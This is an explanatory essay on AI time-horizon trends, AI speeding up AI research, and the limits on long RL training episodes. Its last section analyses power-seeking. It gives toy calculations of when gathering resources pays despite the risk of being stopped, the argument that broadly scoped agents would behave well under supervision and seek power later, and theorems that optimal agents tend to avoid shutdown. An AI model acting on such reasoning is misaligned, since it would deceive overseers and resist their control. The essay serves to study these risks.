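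Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get little harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so a doubling of the time horizon in that range reflects less progress than it would where difficulty rises faster. Part of the progress that models made during the GPT-4 period was therefore easier than it appears on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their method nearly agrees with METR's for the strongest models. When they gave each model a general ability score instead of a horizon, the scores followed METR's estimates almost perfectly after rescaling, so the steady rise doesn't depend on measuring difficulty in minutes. But there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, the upper end of the tasks they studied. If it rose little between a week and a month, models would advance through that range quickly,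 while a steep rise could delay them for years.

The most serious doubt is still that METR's tasks resemble the easily checked ones on which developers train. Models may have practised on tasks similar to those in the test, and if this practice has increased over time, the measured trend would be too steep. Similar trends in other fields may not offer much reassurance. In a comment at Transformer, a publication about AI, one critic argued that those comparisons aren't independent, because many of their human times are also guesses and the leading labs fine-tune heavily for all the benchmarks involved.

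### Work that is hard to check

METR's November tests included two kinds of work that a script can't score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Task length can't explain the second result, since grading an argument takes a person far less than 12 hours. The lack of quick, clear feedback is a likelier cause. Developers can use a script to reward a million bug fixes, but they may need months of use to learn whether an evaluation was worth building, and experts may still disagree. If feedback is the cause, even a long horizon on debugging is weak evidence that a model has good judgement.

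Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, after rating models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. None of the models' designs was useful, but how bad that result is also depends on how many human designs the same staff would have rejected.

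OpenAI's internal figures are closer to everyday work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from staff without further help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Feedback alone doesn't easily explain this gap, because tests can check much of the serving code, whereas monitoring a training run takes some judgement. Serving code may be harder because it has to fit into a large system with many unwritten requirements.

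A 50% horizon of around three hours is far below what METR's trend would suggest for late 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) made the comparison at 80% success. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

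Several things could make this gap look larger than it is. The METR-style horizons were converted from another index, not measured directly. The hours may also differ in meaning, because METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI counts the hours of engineers who know the code, two of its hours may equal many of METR's. Naam also considers the objection that some tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks staff hand over can't be done as described, no model can reach 80% at any length, so even an excellent model would have a very short 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would be affected less. Still, it would take all of these together to explain a 33-fold difference, and some of it is probably real, since METR had already found that models do worse on messy tasks.

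The gap in level doesn't imply slower progress. On METR's type of curve, OpenAI's rise from 23% in March to 46% in October is an increase of about 1.05 in the log odds. The curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have slopes β of about 0.70 and 0.37. With slopes in that range, OpenAI's improvement equals 1.5 to 2.8 doublings of the 50% horizon in seven months, or one every 2.5 to 4.7 months, which is close to METR's recent pace. This assumes that staff handed over similar tasks in both months. They may well have become more ambitious, which would make the calculation an underestimate. However, Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

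In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model built for long runs disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. METR's scale can't measure this result, because it defines a task's length as the time people need to complete it, and nobody had completed this one in 80 years. The result is strong evidence that models can do more than combine familiar steps, but much weaker evidence about running a company, where, unlike in mathematics, no proof can settle whether a decision was right.

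### Faster AI research

None of these results amounts to a tenfold rise in economic growth. They bear more directly on the shortcut Cotra proposed in 2022, in which AI first automates AI research and the resulting systems do the remaining work. On that route, the key measure is how much AI already speeds up its own development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed outside study of this. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop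 it from growing.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, since they continue the faster trend. One could still argue for a single jump based on the released models alone.

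Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If each contributes one unit a year, raising the total from two units to four without extra computing power would require algorithms to contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original progress, the required speed-up would be 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

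Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments stays the same, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work from researchers. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the work needed may now be about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

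A tenfold gain would be hard to reach at OpenAI's success rates. Suppose a researcher has ten three-hour tasks, an agent completes 46% of them, and checking each attempt takes 15 minutes. The researcher spends 2.5 hours checking and 16.2 hours doing the failed tasks, instead of 30 hours doing all ten, and so works only 1.6 times as fast. A tenfold gain would take far higher success rates, or a lot of partial help, which OpenAI's measure leaves out because it covers only unaided work. Agents may also run many experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Anthropic could be further ahead than OpenAI, or the staff reports could be too generous. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

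The forecasters nonetheless changed their forecasts substantially, and METR's assessment was their most important single piece of evidence. They all now expect that sometime in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it apparently was by November 2026. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

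METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A model that can't replace researchers can still make them much faster while they choose the questions and discard the bad answers. In METR's judgement tests, models were weakest at those two parts of the work.

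### What training produced the longer horizons?

A rising time horizon shows that models can do longer tasks, but not how they learned to do them. Labs seldom publish the lengths of their training episodes. A developer might have kept episodes short and relied on the skills carrying over to longer tasks, lengthened the episodes as the tasks got longer, or done some of each.

The timing of the speed-up doesn't show whether training on short tasks or long ones caused it. Developers greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025, and horizons began to double faster, but developers could have used that compute for more short episodes or for longer ones. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. No single model brought a very large jump. GPT-5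 reached a little over two hours by METR's figures at the time, although there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Better software for managing a model's memory may also have lengthened horizons without any change in training.

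To tell the explanations apart, researchers would first need to know how long the episodes were in each phase of training and what share of the compute went to each length. They would need the lengths in human hours as well as tokens, because a model might take one hour to finish a task that takes a human 16 hours. Someone who compared that one-hour episode with a 16-hour horizon would wrongly conclude that the model had extrapolated sixteenfold.

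Researchers could next examine how success changes around the length of the longest training episode. If a developer trained a model only on tasks that take humans up to two hours, a smooth decline in success through two hours and beyond would probably mean that the skills carry over to longer tasks. A sharp drop just past two hours would probably mean that the model learned to work only at familiar lengths. METR's curve can't show such a drop because its formula makes every decline smooth, so researchers would need the raw success rates at each length. They would also need far more than 31 tasks above eight hours, some from fields the developer hadn't trained on, so that they don't mistake familiarity with the test for a general skill.

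A controlled experiment would be more convincing. A developer could train two copies of one pretrained model with equal compute on the same kinds of work, one on episodes of up to an hour and the other on episodes of up to eight hours. Both copies would then attempt tasks of 4, 16 and 40 hours with the same tools. If they did equally well, the longer episodes added nothing that short ones couldn't. If the first copy fell behind mainly on tasks longer than an hour, much of the second copy's ability on those tasks came from the longer episodes. Motwani and colleagues made a similar comparison on school maths, using a small model and chains of a few problems, and the longer chains clearly helped.

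The experiment would be expensive at this scale, but labs may already have a cheaper substitute in the copies of a model that developers routinely save during training. A lab that lengthened its episodes partway through training could measure the time horizons of copies saved just before and just after the change, and check whether the time horizon had been rising at the same pace throughout.

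## How training episodes get longer and what limits their length

Training episodes have grown from a single chatbot reply to hours of work with tools. Labs seldom give a full account of episode length, but technical reports from 2025 and 2026 contain enough figures for a partial record.

### From single replies to hours of work

Pretraining corrects a model after every token. The reinforcement learning that turned language models into chatbots used longer episodes, usually one reply each. A reward model scored each episode by predicting people's preferences. The reward depended only on what a rater could see in a few hundred words.

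Longer episodes became practical with mathematics and coding problems whose final answers a script can check, regardless of how much reasoning comes first. *KIMI K1.5* summarizes a January 2025 technical report on a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. It describes reinforcement learning with up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning, about ten times as many as DeepSeek's R1 used on a competition problem.

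Agents fill their context windows faster, since they also have to read search results, files and error messages. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a 2025 search agent that would have filled its context window after about 10 rounds, but software that managed its context extended training episodes to more than 50 rounds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes reinforcement learning software built to handle sequences of a million tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of three or four words per subjective second, a million tokens is roughly 50 to 70 subjective hours. This is within the medium range that Cotra considered for the effective horizon, though the effective horizon can be much shorter than the episode.

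Figures for episode length in hours are harder to find. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take it more than 12 hours per paper. They considered training on complete attempts infeasible, so they cut attempts off earlier, for example after two hours, and raised the limit in stages.

Companies report longer runs by models that have finished training. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) reports that this coding model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. *GLM-5.1*, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes an eight-hour run in which the model built a Linux desktop system from scratch. Kimi (2026) announced in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run.

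| Date | Model | Reported length | Training or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | 128,000 tokens | Training |
| 2025 | Kimi-Researcher | More than 50 rounds | Training |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 200 to 300 tool calls | Use |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | Use |
| February 2026 | KLong | Rising time limits, such as 2 hours | Training |
| March 2026 | Cursor's Composer | Hundreds of actions | Training |
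| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 8 hours; 1,700 steps | Use |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Up to a million tokens | Training |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 48 hours | Use |
| October 2026 | Long-MDR | 128,000 tokens; at least 75 tool turns | Training |

The record is too incomplete to give a growth rate, and the companies' own comparisons need checking. According to VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?*, Lou, a leader at Z.ai, wrote that agents could do about 20 steps at the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 could do 1,700, an 85-fold increase. But TestingCatalog (2025) had already reported 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Measured from that figure, the increase is six- to ninefold.

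How long models work in use is also weak evidence of how long their training episodes were. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". Their training episodes need not have been that long, because a model that has learned to summarise its work and carry on can repeat the cycle many more times in use than it did in training.

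Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, expects episodes to stay well short of a year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that developers might do reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". He was only guessing about the future, and he was not speaking for Google DeepMind. In a shortened version of the remark that circulates online, labs are doing reinforcement learning over a week at most "for now", which makes it sound like a report of current practice.

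### Outlasting the context window

The most demanding tasks require episodes too long to fit in the context window. One solution is to train the model to summarise its own work.

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain how Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is trained to summarize its own work. When the text reaches a set length, the software prompts the model for a summary. The model reasons about what it will need, writes a summary that includes the remaining tasks, and continues from that summary alone. This can happen several times in one episode. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. A summary that leaves out an essential fact tends to lead to failure, so training makes summaries like it less likely.

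Cassano and Rush compared Composer's trained summaries with those from an untrained method that used a carefully worded prompt thousands of tokens long. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 for the other method, and halved the loss of accuracy that summarising causes. In one test, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on an unusual simulated processor. It compressed more than 100,000 tokens of work into a summary of about 1,000, which listed what was still broken and what to try next.

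OpenAI uses a similar process, which it calls compaction, and describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows.

Liu and colleagues trained the KLong agent on thousands of long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reproduce research papers, cut into overlapping pieces that fit its context window. Each piece began with the task and Claude's reading of the paper, so the agent always had the essential background. This training raised the average length of the agent's attempts from 115 turns to 733, and its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning then added 6.7 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, which a developer that already has the strongest model cannot do.

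### Getting more out of each episode

An agent early in training learns little from very long episodes. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes this problem in agents that research questions using text and images. At first, the agents wasted a lot of compute on long episodes. Later, their behaviour became too uniform, and progress could stall while they still had more to learn. The paper's method starts by training the agents to imitate a teacher model's predictions, lengthens the episodes gradually, and restores some variety whenever it falls too low. Motwani and colleagues similarly found that a curriculum of chained maths problems helped.

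Liu and colleagues' rising time limits are also a curriculum, but unlike in Motwani's, the agent usually doesn't finish the task when the limit is short, such as two hours for a 12-hour task. A judge model scores whatever code exists at the cut-off against a detailed list of criteria. The agent gets partial credit this way, but it may also learn to write code that scores well early instead of laying groundwork that would help in the tenth hour. Later stages with longer limits would then have to undo that habit.

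Intermediate rewards are another way to avoid waiting for a rare success. *Agent World Model* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for completing a task, 0.1 for completing part of it and 0 otherwise. If the agent makes a badly formatted tool call, the attempt ends at once with a negative reward, which also saves the compute needed to continue. Format is easy to check at each step, but it is much harder to check whether a step was wise. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) points out that a wrong tool call may become visible only many turns later, and that an agent that stops too early can still sound fluent. A rater who judges each step by its appearance would miss both mistakes. Labelling every step is also expensive.

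A developer can instead train a *value function*, a model that estimates from the current situation how well the task will turn out. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance of success before an edit and 50% after. The edit can then receive a credit of 0.2 immediately, even if the task won't end for days. If the estimates are good, this largely solves the problem of delay. But the value function has to learn from finished long tasks, or from something that resembles them, and the agent may find actions that raise the estimate without improving the result. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that value functions take extra memory and computing power when the models are large.

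Many developers therefore save compute by doing without a value function and comparing several attempts at the same task. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, and every action in the best attempt gets a credit of 0.3. However, the developer has to run each long task several times, and useless actions get the same credit as good ones in the same attempt. *ToolVerse* (2026) refines the method by giving each turn its own credit, and reports that this made training more stable. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), developers increasingly use intermediate signals to make up for sparse final rewards.

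For work that a script can't check, developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. DeepSeek trains its model both to do the work and to score its own attempts against written criteria. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on an earlier model, says that simple reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit with superficial features, while judges that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but less consistent. This trade-off matters more for long tasks than for single replies, because one noisy score decides the credit for hundreds of actions.

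### Finding enough long tasks

Reinforcement learning also requires environments where the model can practise. For software tasks, each environment is an isolated computer, or *sandbox*, with a program to work on and a way to check the result. Z.ai built more than 10,000 of these environments from real software problems for GLM-5. DeepSeek's system can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

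People can't write enough long tasks by hand, so developers have begun to automate the writing too. In the KLong project, one agent collected papers from leading conferences, and another read each paper and its official code to write the scoring criteria. This produced thousands of tasks, each requiring hours of work. The agent in training couldn't look at the official code. *ToolVerse* goes further by building environments with many general-purpose tools and then writing tasks that require the agent to combine those tools.

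Time can also run faster in a simulated environment than in real life. Some training tasks include a simulated user who answers the agent in seconds, whereas a real customer might reply the next morning. A simulated shop could run through a year of sales in an hour. But an agent that practises in the shop learns how simulated customers respond to a price rise. If nobody knows how real customers would respond, running the simulation faster only gives the agent more practice at the wrong task.

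Learning from deployment avoids this problem, because customers already give models real jobs that last for days and have real results. But each job usually happens only once, so there is no group of attempts to compare. An agent that experiments to learn may also harm the customer, and the outcome may be due to luck or the customer's decisions.

OpenAI described a more cautious process in July 2026. When a long-running model misbehaved in internal use, staff paused access and turned the incidents into tests. They also found that models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. In this process, people decide what a model should learn from its mistakes in use, instead of automatically rewarding it based on how a customer's project turned out six months later.

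### Five hundred updates

Long episodes make training slow even when the supply of tasks is unlimited. Suppose, for illustration, that training needs 500 updates to the model, and each update must use episodes produced by the latest version. With one-hour episodes, the run takes 500 hours, or about 21 days. With one-week episodes, it takes 500 weeks, or about 9.6 years. Running a million episodes in parallel makes each update more reliable, but each update still has to wait a week for its episodes to finish.

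The developer can relax this by overlapping the episodes. Each day, the latest model starts a new batch of week-long tasks while earlier batches continue. The first result arrives after 7 days, and one more arrives every day after that, so all 500 updates take 506 days. In general, if episodes last L days and a new batch starts every d days, N updates take

L + (N − 1) × d

days. The price is that the model has changed by the time a batch finishes. It has had L/d − 1 updates since the batch began.

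| Episode length | One batch at a time | A new batch every day | Updates missed by each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 0 |
| 1 week | 9.6 years | 1.4 years | 6 |
| 30 days | 41 years | 1.4 years | 29 |
| 1 year | 500 years | 2.4 years | 364 |

The last column gives the lag once results are arriving steadily. Until the first results arrive, every batch comes from the untrained model. With year-long episodes, the developer would start 365 batches in that time, so nearly three-quarters of the 500 updates would use the untrained model's behaviour.

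Starting batches more often has the same effect. If a new batch of week-long tasks started every hour, 500 updates would take only 28 days. But 168 batches would have to run at once, and each would be 167 updates out of date when it finished.

### What stale experience costs

Old experience is less useful because it shows how well actions worked for an earlier version of the model. The standard correction gives more weight to actions that the current model is more likely to take than the earlier version was. If an action had a probability of 10% when the episode ran and has 20% now, it counts double.

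Over a long episode, these corrections multiply. If the current model is 5% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the whole episode should count about 130 times as much, and if it is 5% less likely, about 0.006 times as much. A few episodes would then dominate the update. Developers avoid this by correcting each token separately and limiting the size of the correction, as Z.ai did for *GLM-5*. This makes training stable, but the correction is no longer exact, and experience from a very different model contributes little or moves the current model in a slightly wrong direction.

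The harm from this mismatch depends on how fast the model changes. Six small updates late in training might barely matter, while six large ones early on could change how the agent approaches the whole task. A lower learning rate reduces the mismatch, but the model then learns less from each update, which partly defeats the purpose of overlapping.

The developer can also update a model in the middle of an episode. Liu and colleagues carried unfinished attempts into the next round of training, where a newer version of the model continued them. An attempt may then contain the work of several versions. One reward at the end covers all of that work, so a good finish by a later version can give undeserved credit to a poor start by an earlier one.

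Z.ai used overlapping mainly to keep expensive chips busy. If all episodes in a batch must finish before the next update, a single slow one can delay the update. Liu and colleagues had the opposite problem because their fixed time limit made most attempts end at the same moment. This left the judge model with a long queue and the machines that ran the agents idle.

Longer episodes are also more likely to be interrupted. If there is a 1% chance each hour that a machine fails or another job takes it over, 99% of one-hour episodes finish without interruption, but only 18% of week-long ones do. DeepSeek found that restarting interrupted attempts from the beginning would bias training, because shorter responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would learn to be brief. DeepSeek's software records every token and the result of every command so that an interrupted attempt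 can resume where it stopped.

Money limits episode length less than time does, at least for episodes of up to a week. Suppose each of the 500 updates uses 1,000 episodes and an hour of agent work costs $5 (both figures are invented). One-hour episodes then cost $2.5 million in total, and one-week episodes cost $420 million. A leading lab could pay $420 million if it expected a large improvement, but it couldn't wait the 9.6 years that 500 one-week updates would take. Shorter episodes might also improve the model more for the same money, because a pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information however long the attempt.

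### Slow work and a slow world

Many tasks take a long time only because people are slow. Kimi reports that Kimi K3 completed an astrophysics calculation in about two hours that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It read more than 20 papers and wrote more than 3,000 lines of code. With two-hour episodes, 500 sequential updates take 42 days. Kimi chose this example, and the agent was reproducing known relations, so the average speed-up may be much smaller. But if agents generally worked 20 to 40 times as fast as people, they would do a 2,000-hour working year's work in 50 to 100 hours.

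Using more agents can help when a task divides into parts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) notes that when an agent makes tool calls one at a time, its running time grows in proportion to the number of calls. Moonshot therefore used reinforcement learning to train a system of agents that work in parallel.

Some delays don't depend on the agent. Suppose a drug project needs one year of human planning and analysis and five years of following patients. An agent that works 30 times as fast cuts the planning and analysis to 12 days, but the project still takes just over five years. The project uses little computing power because the agent is idle most of the time, but a developer can't collect many results this way. Building a company has the same problem.

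Many tasks mix fast steps with slow ones. Kimi K3's chip worked in simulation, which an agent can run as often as needed, but manufacturing and testing the chip would have taken months. In machine-learning research, the agent writes code quickly and then waits for an experiment to run. Faster chips shorten that wait, but nothing comparable shortens the wait to see how a patient's disease progresses.

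If the goal is a company's annual profit, Carlsmith concludes, there isn't enough time to train a model on many year-long attempts. Models also don't stay current for that long. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, so a year-long episode that began when K2 Thinking was released would end about four months after K3 had replaced it. The result could still help to train a successor, but mainly as a historical record.

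Developers could use existing records in the same way. A model can predict the outcome of a years-old drug trial that isn't in its training data and receive a reward within seconds, because the result is already known. This teaches forecasting, but the records don't show what would have happened if the researchers had chosen another dose, which a model has to know to run a trial well. To teach that, developers would have to rely on overseers' judgement, a simulation, or skills that carry over from shorter work.

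### Forecasts of longer training

By this arithmetic, Shah's limit of a week or a month looks reasonable for ordinary training runs. Month-long episodes could still be useful at the end of a curriculum, when the model needs only a few corrections. Fifty updates with a new batch each day would take 79 days. A full run of 500 updates would take more than a year, and the developer would have to train on experience that is 29 updates old. Better value functions could make such episodes unnecessary, and the training horizon might then stop growing even as models took on longer projects.

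*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up much of the computing budget. Its best guess, in early 2026, was a return to one doubling every seven months during 2026 and 2027. Developers could at first expand reinforcement learning with little extra computing power. If it takes 1% of the computing budget, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. If it already takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The essay predicted that the rapid expansion would probably not last much more than another year. Longer episodes would bring that limit closer, since each one uses more computing power.

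One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because METR's 80% time horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier rate of growth after o3. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where AI was speeding up the research, suggests otherwise. The essay allowed for this possibility, so its argument about computing budgets may be correct even though its best guess now looks doubtful.

AI may be able to supply some of the missing tasks itself. In July 2026, *ToolVerse* named the narrow range of environments as one of three main limits on training agents, along with the complexity of tool use and credit assignment, and proposed building environments automatically. The thousands of paper-reproduction tasks behind KLong are good evidence that automation works for jobs of several hours. But those tasks start from published papers with working code, so their scoring criteria can be based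 on a known answer. Automation may well end the shortage of long tasks with known answers, while tasks that require a new discovery, or a judgement that can be confirmed only much later, remain very scarce.

Carlsmith's point about year-long episodes suggests that slow feedback could delay full automation by years, though Carlsmith gives no date or length for the delay. The delay depends heavily on the kind of work. Most AI research experiments give results within hours or days, so Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast for that field can be right even if models take much longer to learn to run clinical trials. If each trial lasts five years, ten sequential updates would take fifty years, so no developer will teach a model that way. Slow feedback will therefore delay the automation of clinical trials only to the extent that judgement, simulation, old records and practice on shorter tasks cannot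 replace direct experience.

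## Why a longer horizon makes power more useful

A model that can carry out projects lasting weeks or months could also use that ability to gain money, computing power or influence. People who worry that it will do so assume that an agent with distant goals has more reason to gather power because it has more time to use that power.

The idea that a longer horizon makes power more useful builds on the thesis of instrumental convergence. In his 2012 version of the thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents to drivers, nearly all of whom have to refuel at some point,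 wherever they are going. But a driver going only two streets away can usually make the trip without refuelling.

### When gathering resources pays

Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of something it values per step. It can also stop for 10 steps to gather resources, and then produce 2 units per step. With T steps left, it produces T units if it keeps working as before, and 2(T − 10) units if it gathers resources first. Gathering resources therefore produces more only if more than 20 steps remain.

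Now add a 30% chance that people notice and stop the agent, which then earns nothing. Gathering yields 0.7 × 2(T − 10) on average, or 1.4T − 14, which is more than T only if more than 35 steps remain. In general, if gathering takes c steps, multiplies output by m and succeeds with probability q, it pays when

T > q × m × c / (q × m − 1)

This holds only if q × m is greater than 1. Otherwise gathering never pays, however long the agent has.

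| Steps spent gathering | Output afterwards | Chance that people stop the agent | Steps that must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Doubled | None | More than 20 |
| 10 | Doubled | 5% | More than 21 |
| 10 | Doubled | 30% | More than 35 |
| 10 | Doubled | 50% | Never pays |
| 1 | Doubled | None | More than 2 |

Some agents have no fixed end date but care less about later steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, ordinary work is worth 1/(1 − γ) and gathering first is worth 2γ^10/(1 − γ). Without risk, gathering is better when γ^10 is more than one half, or when γ is above about 0.933. With the 30% risk, γ has to be above about 0.967.

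A model with a short horizon can still have reasons to seek power. With ten minutes to fix a bug, it might find an administrator's password in one step and work twice as fast from then on. The last row of the table shows that this is worth doing even with only three steps left. A short horizon mainly removes the reason for slow investments, such as building up savings or winning people's trust.

The size of the goal matters too. An agent that wants 15 units as soon as possible gets them in 15 steps by ordinary work, but needs 17.5 steps if it gathers resources first. If it only has to deliver the 15 units by step 1,000, it can easily do so without extra resources, and the risk of being stopped is a good reason not to seek them. So a distant deadline makes power more useful only if the goal is also large, open-ended or hard to secure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*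 (2022) accordingly makes its claim about power-seeking for misaligned goals that are "broadly-scoped", which roughly means they extend over long periods or large scales.

The same paper argues that systems with such goals would behave well while they expected supervisors to penalise them, and seek power more directly later. An agent with a long horizon loses little by waiting in this way. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and the 30% risk will disappear after 100 steps. Gathering at once yields 1,386 units on average, while working normally for 100 steps and then gathering yields 1,880. With only 40 steps left, the agent can't wait for the risk to disappear, and taking it gains only 2 units on average. An agent with very distant goals may therefore seek power less often in the short run than one with moderately distant goals, which makes good behaviour under supervision weaker evidence about its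 aims.

### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a general version of the idea. They modeled the world as a *Markov decision process* with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent's action moves it to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and each state has a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later rewards get. A policy, or way of choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

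They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

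The theorems concern what "most" reward functions favour. Each reward function yields a set of reward functions, one for every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal over an alternative if, in every such set, at least as many reward functions favour the action as favour the alternative.

Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate if the possible futures after one action contain an exact, step-for-step copy of those after the other action. Few environments meet this condition. When γ equals 1, only the average reward in the long run matters, so a looser condition is enough, and only the places where the agent can end up have to match. The researchers show that these agents tend not to stay forever in any given state. Many models treat shutdown as a state the agent never leaves, so in those models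 the agents tend to avoid it.

A small example shows the effect of the discount rate, γ. An agent can either shut down or walk through a hall into any of nine rooms and stay there. Each place, including the shutdown state, has a fixed reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that the agent gets for every step it spends there. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with the hall, so it prefers shutdown half the time. An agent that cares only about the long run compares shutdown with the best of the nine rooms, so it prefers shutdown one time in ten. For values of γ between these extremes, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is 0.5 − 0.4γ, which is 14% when γ is 0.9.

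In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many non-optimal agents whose behaviour readily changes when their goal does. They also made "most" more precise. In a toy environment where the earlier paper had shown that at least half of the reassignments favour avoiding shutdown, they showed that at least three-quarters do.

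Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 will hoard resources at other people's expense. They also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour under most reward functions.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose rewards at random, so a count of all possible reward functions may be a poor guide to the agents they build. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) counted only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is elsewhere.

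The researchers then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that:

- the agent has learned a goal that works like a reward function, drawn at random from those that fit the training;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative;
- the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training;
- the discount factor is high enough.

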